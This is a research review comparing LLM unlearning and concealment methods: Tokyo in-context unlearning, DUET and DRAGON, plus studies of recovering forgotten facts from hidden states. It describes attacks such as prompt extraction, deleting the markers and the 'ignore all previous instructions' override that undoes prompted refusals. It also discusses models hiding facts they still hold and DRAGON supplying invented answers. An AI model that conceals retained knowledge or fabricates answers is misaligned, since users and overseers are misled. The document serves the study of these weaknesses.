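Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a separate decoder for each layer of several unlearned models. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's unembedding matrix and learned to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained it on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. For example, when asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, one unlearned Llama 2 7B model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. Across three benchmarks, the decoders recovered substantial information that was missing from the models' outputs.

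The paper also proves that a model can hide information from its output without losing it. Suppose a change to the hidden state adds 3 to every token's score. The softmax function depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities stay the same. A model could therefore store a fact along such a direction, written v, without the fact affecting the output at all. The theorem covers directions that come close to this. If S is the sensitive fact, R the hidden state, Z the output and C the prompt with any text generated so far, then under certain assumptions about the noise:

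I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

I denotes mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The fact shifts the hidden state along v by an average amount μ, whose variance is Var(μ) and whose entropy power, a measure of spread, is N. The noise along v has variance τ². The number ε measures how unevenly a move along v changes the tokens' scores. When ε is 0, the output reveals nothing about the fact beyond what the prompt does, but the lower bound on what the hidden state reveals is unchanged. This shows that concealment is possible, but not that any particular model works this way.

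The decoder results are also limited because a decoder can find information that the model never uses, and it can learn about a subject from its own training questions. A bigger problem for the Tokyo models is that the decoder could learn to copy the target from the prompt, so the test would need targets that do not contain the answer.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer "I don't know" to the facts about a few invented authors, and found that this mainly altered the later layers. They estimated the direction in which unlearning shifts the hidden states, using other authors to avoid reintroducing the forgotten facts. Subtracting that direction as the model ran recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B, while random directions recovered much less. These figures are upper limits, because the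 researchers used the forgotten questions to choose the strength of the correction. If a similar correction made the Tokyo models answer instead of saying "forgot", and copying could be ruled out, it would be good evidence that the answer is intact and a removable signal suppresses it.

### A test within one model

The Tokyo models also allow a simpler test that needs no second model, because the same model both gives and withholds the fact. One could run it on the "Paris" and "Japan" prompts, then copy the last token's hidden state from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. If the last layer makes the decision by attending to the target, a state copied after layer 31 would not yet contain that decision. The last layer would attend to "Japan" between the markers, and the model would still answer "Paris". But if a state copied after layer 20 made the model output "forgot", the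 decision would already have been present by that layer, even if the lens did not detect it.

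## Where withheld knowledge still shows, and when concealment is enough

A model that reliably answers "forgot" can still reveal the fact it withholds. Some leaks come from the design of the prompt, and others occur because the fact stays in the weights, where it can affect answers to other questions. How much these leaks matter depends on why someone wants the fact withheld.

### What the prompt gives away

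In-context knowledge unlearning requires the secret to be in the prompt. To hide a supplier's name from the outside consultant, the company's software has to write that name between the markers, so a consultant who gets the model to repeat its prompt can read it. The company also has to know in advance which words to hide. The prompts in the paper mark one target each, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a long list.

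The reply "forgot" can also leak information. *Literature Review*, a blog post about the paper, points out that it reveals the defence to an adversary and confirms that the topic is sensitive. Harmless questions can trigger the same reply. If the target is "Paris", the model should also say "forgot" when asked for the capital of France. A consultant who suspects that the secret supplier is Siemens could ask a harmless question whose answer is "Siemens", and "forgot" would support the guess. The trained models make mistakes, but a few more such questions would help to rule those out.

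Takashiro and colleagues chose the word to avoid false answers, which would hide the defence better but mislead an honest user. The model can sometimes leave the fact out without comment, as when it described Rome and New York and omitted Paris. But that question asked for three cities, so the gap was easy to see.

Without the markers, the model's answer to the same question includes Paris. This is the intended behavior, though the paper's only evidence for it is this one example, with no score. It also makes the protection depend on the company controlling the prompt. A consultant who can edit the whole prompt can delete the markers, and one who can only add text might get the model to ignore them. The paper reports no test of either.

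*Literature Review* doubts that the method is worth the effort when companies already have access controls and prompt filters. Takashiro and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that a filter that deletes forbidden words from a finished answer can leave broken text, while their model writes fluently without them. But neither approach deals with a fact that influences an answer without appearing in it.

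### How a withheld fact affects other answers

Suppose the company wants to hide that a supplier will close its factory in March, and the consultant asks whether to sign a two-year contract with that supplier. If the model advises against it, the consultant learns something about the supplier, even though the model never mentioned the closure. The Tokyo training doesn't discourage this, because the answer here is "no", and the training teaches the model to answer normally whenever the answer is not the target.

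The closest evidence comes from models prompted to ignore everything after a certain date. Researchers want to use such prompts to test forecasting on old data. A model asked to predict share prices for 2010 to 2015 may have seen those prices in training, so accurate predictions would be little evidence that it can forecast unless the prompt made it ignore what happened later.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tried this with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. They wrote two versions of the instruction and tested three kinds of knowledge:

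- **Direct facts**, such as who is president of the United States. With a cutoff in 2022, the model should name Joe Biden. The average success rate was about 82.5%.
- **Word meanings.** With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock and not the video app. The average was about 70.0%.
- **Events affected by later events.** The average was only about 19.2%.

The third group includes a question about the year of the Tokyo Olympics, with a cutoff of 2018. The right answer is 2020, the year planned at the time. A model that answers 2021 is using its knowledge that the pandemic delayed the Games. The instruction rules out that knowledge, but the question mentions neither the pandemic nor a delay, so it gives no sign that the answer depends on later events. If a Tokyo-style prompt marked "COVID-19" for forgetting, 2021 would even count as correct, because it is the true answer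 and not the target.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did much better on this third group. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 72.3% and 70.1% of cases with the two instructions, and OpenAI's o3 in 47.8% and 53.3%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o succeeded in between 12.5% and 20.1%. Gao and colleagues conclude that these questions require causal reasoning. A model that reasons can work out that the Games follow a four-year cycle and that someone in 2018 would have expected them in 2020.

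In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in a forecasting test. They gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The outcomes of about 200 questions came before the end of every model's training data, so the models had probably seen them. The other outcomes came after all the training data. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast both groups equally well.

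The researchers measured this with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the model's probability for "yes" and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups.

Human forecasters on Metaculus did almost equally well on both groups of questions, scoring 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, which is evidence that the later questions weren't harder. The models' advantage also depended on their training data. On questions about the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on questions that were new to both.

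When the models were asked to reason in writing, their forecasts still benefited from information from after the cutoff, even though an automated check found that at least 98% of the written reasoning was free of it. Reasoning models wrote slightly cleaner explanations than the others but had a larger gap, 0.097 against 0.067. The company therefore could not reliably tell from a model's reasoning whether a secret had influenced its advice.

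The two studies reached different results for reasoning models, but they measured different things. Gao and colleagues offered two answers and counted a success when the instruction made the model switch between them. A model can work out an earlier answer to the Olympics question, but a forecast often has no such answer. A forecast probability can also move partway towards the value a model would give without knowledge of the outcome, while still reflecting that outcome.

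The size of the leak also varied by subject. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. A company's private data would probably appear in few training documents, so it might be easier to suppress, but they did not test this.

Better prompts help to some extent. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the cutoff in one short sentence and then list relevant facts with their dates before answering. On questions about indirectly affected events, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 50.5% to 66.4% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 39.0% to 58.6%, so both models still got at least a third of the answers wrong. A general instruction to think step by step made results worse, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy to 25.1%. Asai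 and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff. Their figures are not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues because they filtered the questions and used a stricter score.

None of these studies tested in-context knowledge unlearning. They prompted models without training them to obey the instruction, and a cutoff date covers a vast number of facts rather than the single one targeted by a Tokyo prompt. Gao and colleagues propose fine-tuning models on cutoff instructions in future work, which would be close to the Tokyo method with a date in place of the target. But to stop indirect leaks, the training would need to include questions whose answers depend on the hidden fact, and reward the answer a model would give if it didn't know that fact.

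### Facts in written reasoning

The models in the Tokyo experiments answer without writing out any reasoning first. A reasoning model could reveal the withheld fact in its reasoning, especially if the training covers only the final answer.

In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They taught it about TOFU's invented authors, with written reasoning for every answer, and then applied several methods that change the weights. One method trained the model to give "I don't know" as its final answer and left the reasoning out of the loss. With 1% of the data selected for forgetting, the facts were mostly gone from the model's answers but still present in its reasoning. It scored 0.918 for forgetting in the answers and 0.082 in the reasoning, where 1 would be complete forgetting.

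The researchers also trained the reasoning, writing examples in which the model considers the question, becomes less and less certain and ends without an answer. This made the scores more even, raising the reasoning score to 0.535 but lowering the answer score to 0.675.

The Tokyo loss also applies only to the reply. A reasoning model trained with it might write that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, note that "Paris" is the target, and then answer "forgot". The company could hide the reasoning from the consultant, but turning the reasoning off might leak the fact in a different way. Yoon and colleagues found that some models seemed to have forgotten a fact but gave it again when forced to skip their reasoning or keep it very short. They tested a single model, so it is unclear how common this is.

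### Which purposes need removal

Access control seems to rule out removing the fact from the model, because employees still need it. Concealment can be enough if outsiders reach the model only through the company's software and the company can tolerate some leakage. It is a poor fit for secrets that outsiders would try hard to extract, or that would show in the model's advice.

Legal erasure calls for removing information, not just concealing it. If a person asks a company to delete their address, concealment leaves the address in the model's weights. With the Tokyo method, the company would also have to keep a separate copy of the address to put between the markers. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) cites the General Data Protection Regulation as a reason to erase such information from a model's parameters. How far the regulation applies to a model's weights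 is a legal question that experiments cannot settle.

The case for removal is clearest when a developer releases the weights. Anyone who downloads the model controls the whole prompt and can leave out the markers. If the developer supplies the LoRA correction as a separate file, the user can leave that out too. The user can also examine the hidden states or train the model further.

Concealment is not enough for forecasting tests, because knowledge of the outcome must not influence the model's forecast. Li and colleagues recommend using only questions resolved after every model's training data ends, so no model has to forget the outcome.

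An unlearned model may be unable to use a removed fact even when the user supplies it, a problem the usual tests miss. Peng and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to Gemma 2B and Qwen3 8B, then asked about the forgotten authors with the answer included in the prompt. On Gemma, performance fell by between 15.5% and 100%. In one example, the prompt explained how an invented author draws on a childhood in Kuwait, and the question asked for that explanation. Five of the six unlearned models failed to answer correctly, and one only repeated a meaningless syllable.

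Peng and colleagues attribute this to the methods mostly penalising the forgotten content, a penalty that carries over to cases where the content is in the prompt. They add a loss term that penalises the unlearned model for differing from the original when both receive the fact in the prompt. Across the three methods they repaired, the average score for using supplied facts rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. Recall without the supplied fact changed by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average.

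This repair weakens the argument that access control requires concealment. The company could remove the secret from the weights and have its software add the relevant document to the prompt when an employee asks. The consultant's prompt would then contain no secret. Better still, the company could keep confidential documents out of the training data and supply them only through prompts. The Tokyo method is more useful when the model has already learned the data and the company cannot remove it reliably.

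### Putting the refusal in the weights or in front of the model

Two methods presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 avoid some of the weaknesses of a marked prompt. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, train a model to behave as if a prompt were present when it isn't. They start with an instruction that makes the model respond as though it had never known the Harry Potter books. The model with this instruction is the teacher, and a copy without it is the student. Training adjusts the student to match the scores that the teacher gives to possible next tokens:

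L(θ) = Σ ℓ(g_θ(x), g_ref(c + x))

Here x is a question, c is the instruction, and g_θ and g_ref are the student's and the teacher's scores for a token before the softmax. ℓ measures the difference between these scores. The sum covers all the training questions and, for each one, the 1,000 tokens the teacher scores highest. About half the questions concern other subjects, so that the student also learns when to answer normally.

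The researchers then told each model to ignore all previous instructions. The table shows how much each model's answers to 500 Harry Potter questions overlapped with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. A lower score means less of the knowledge shows.

| Model | Normal question | Told to ignore previous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.2 3B | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| Original with the instruction | 4.5 | 37.6 |
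| DUET, without the instruction | 6.0 | 7.3 |

A single sentence almost completely undid the prompted refusal. The Tokyo method may have the same weakness, although fine-tuning might make a model follow its markers more reliably than an ordinary model follows an instruction. The result for DUET does not show that the knowledge is gone, because the attack targets an instruction in the prompt and DUET's prompt has none.

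In their conference slides, Zhong and colleagues criticise in-context unlearning because models "pretend to be unlearned". The same could be true of DUET, whose student learns to copy a teacher that still holds the knowledge. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a surface refusal from real forgetting. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a handful of examples brought forgotten behaviour back, so resisting prompts would not be enough for a model whose weights are released. DUET also does not suit the company, since it withholds the subject from every user.

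*DRAGON* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and checks each question before the model receives it. For private records, a detector looks for listed people's names, compares the question with stored paraphrases of questions about them, and also uses a trained classifier. If the combined score passes a threshold, a second model writes instructions for handling the question, and the system adds them to the prompt. The detector caught every question about the forgotten authors in TOFU and 96.7% to 98.9% of questions about hazardous topics.

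This design fits access control better in several ways. The store holds questions but not answers, so the prompt need not contain the secret. The design also works with models that users can reach only through a company's interface, while Takashiro and colleagues say their method is difficult to apply to such models. Wang and colleagues use the same store for everyone, but a company could presumably switch the detector on for consultants and off for employees.

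For legal erasure, DRAGON has much the same problem as the Tokyo method. The fact stays in the weights, and the detector needs a list of the people who asked the company to forget them.

DRAGON also makes the opposite choice about what to tell the user. For private records, it gives the model invented details to answer from. When asked about one author's parents, who are a florist and a game developer, the model describes them as a respected writer and a police officer. The answer does not reveal that anything is hidden, but it would misinform a consultant who relied on it.
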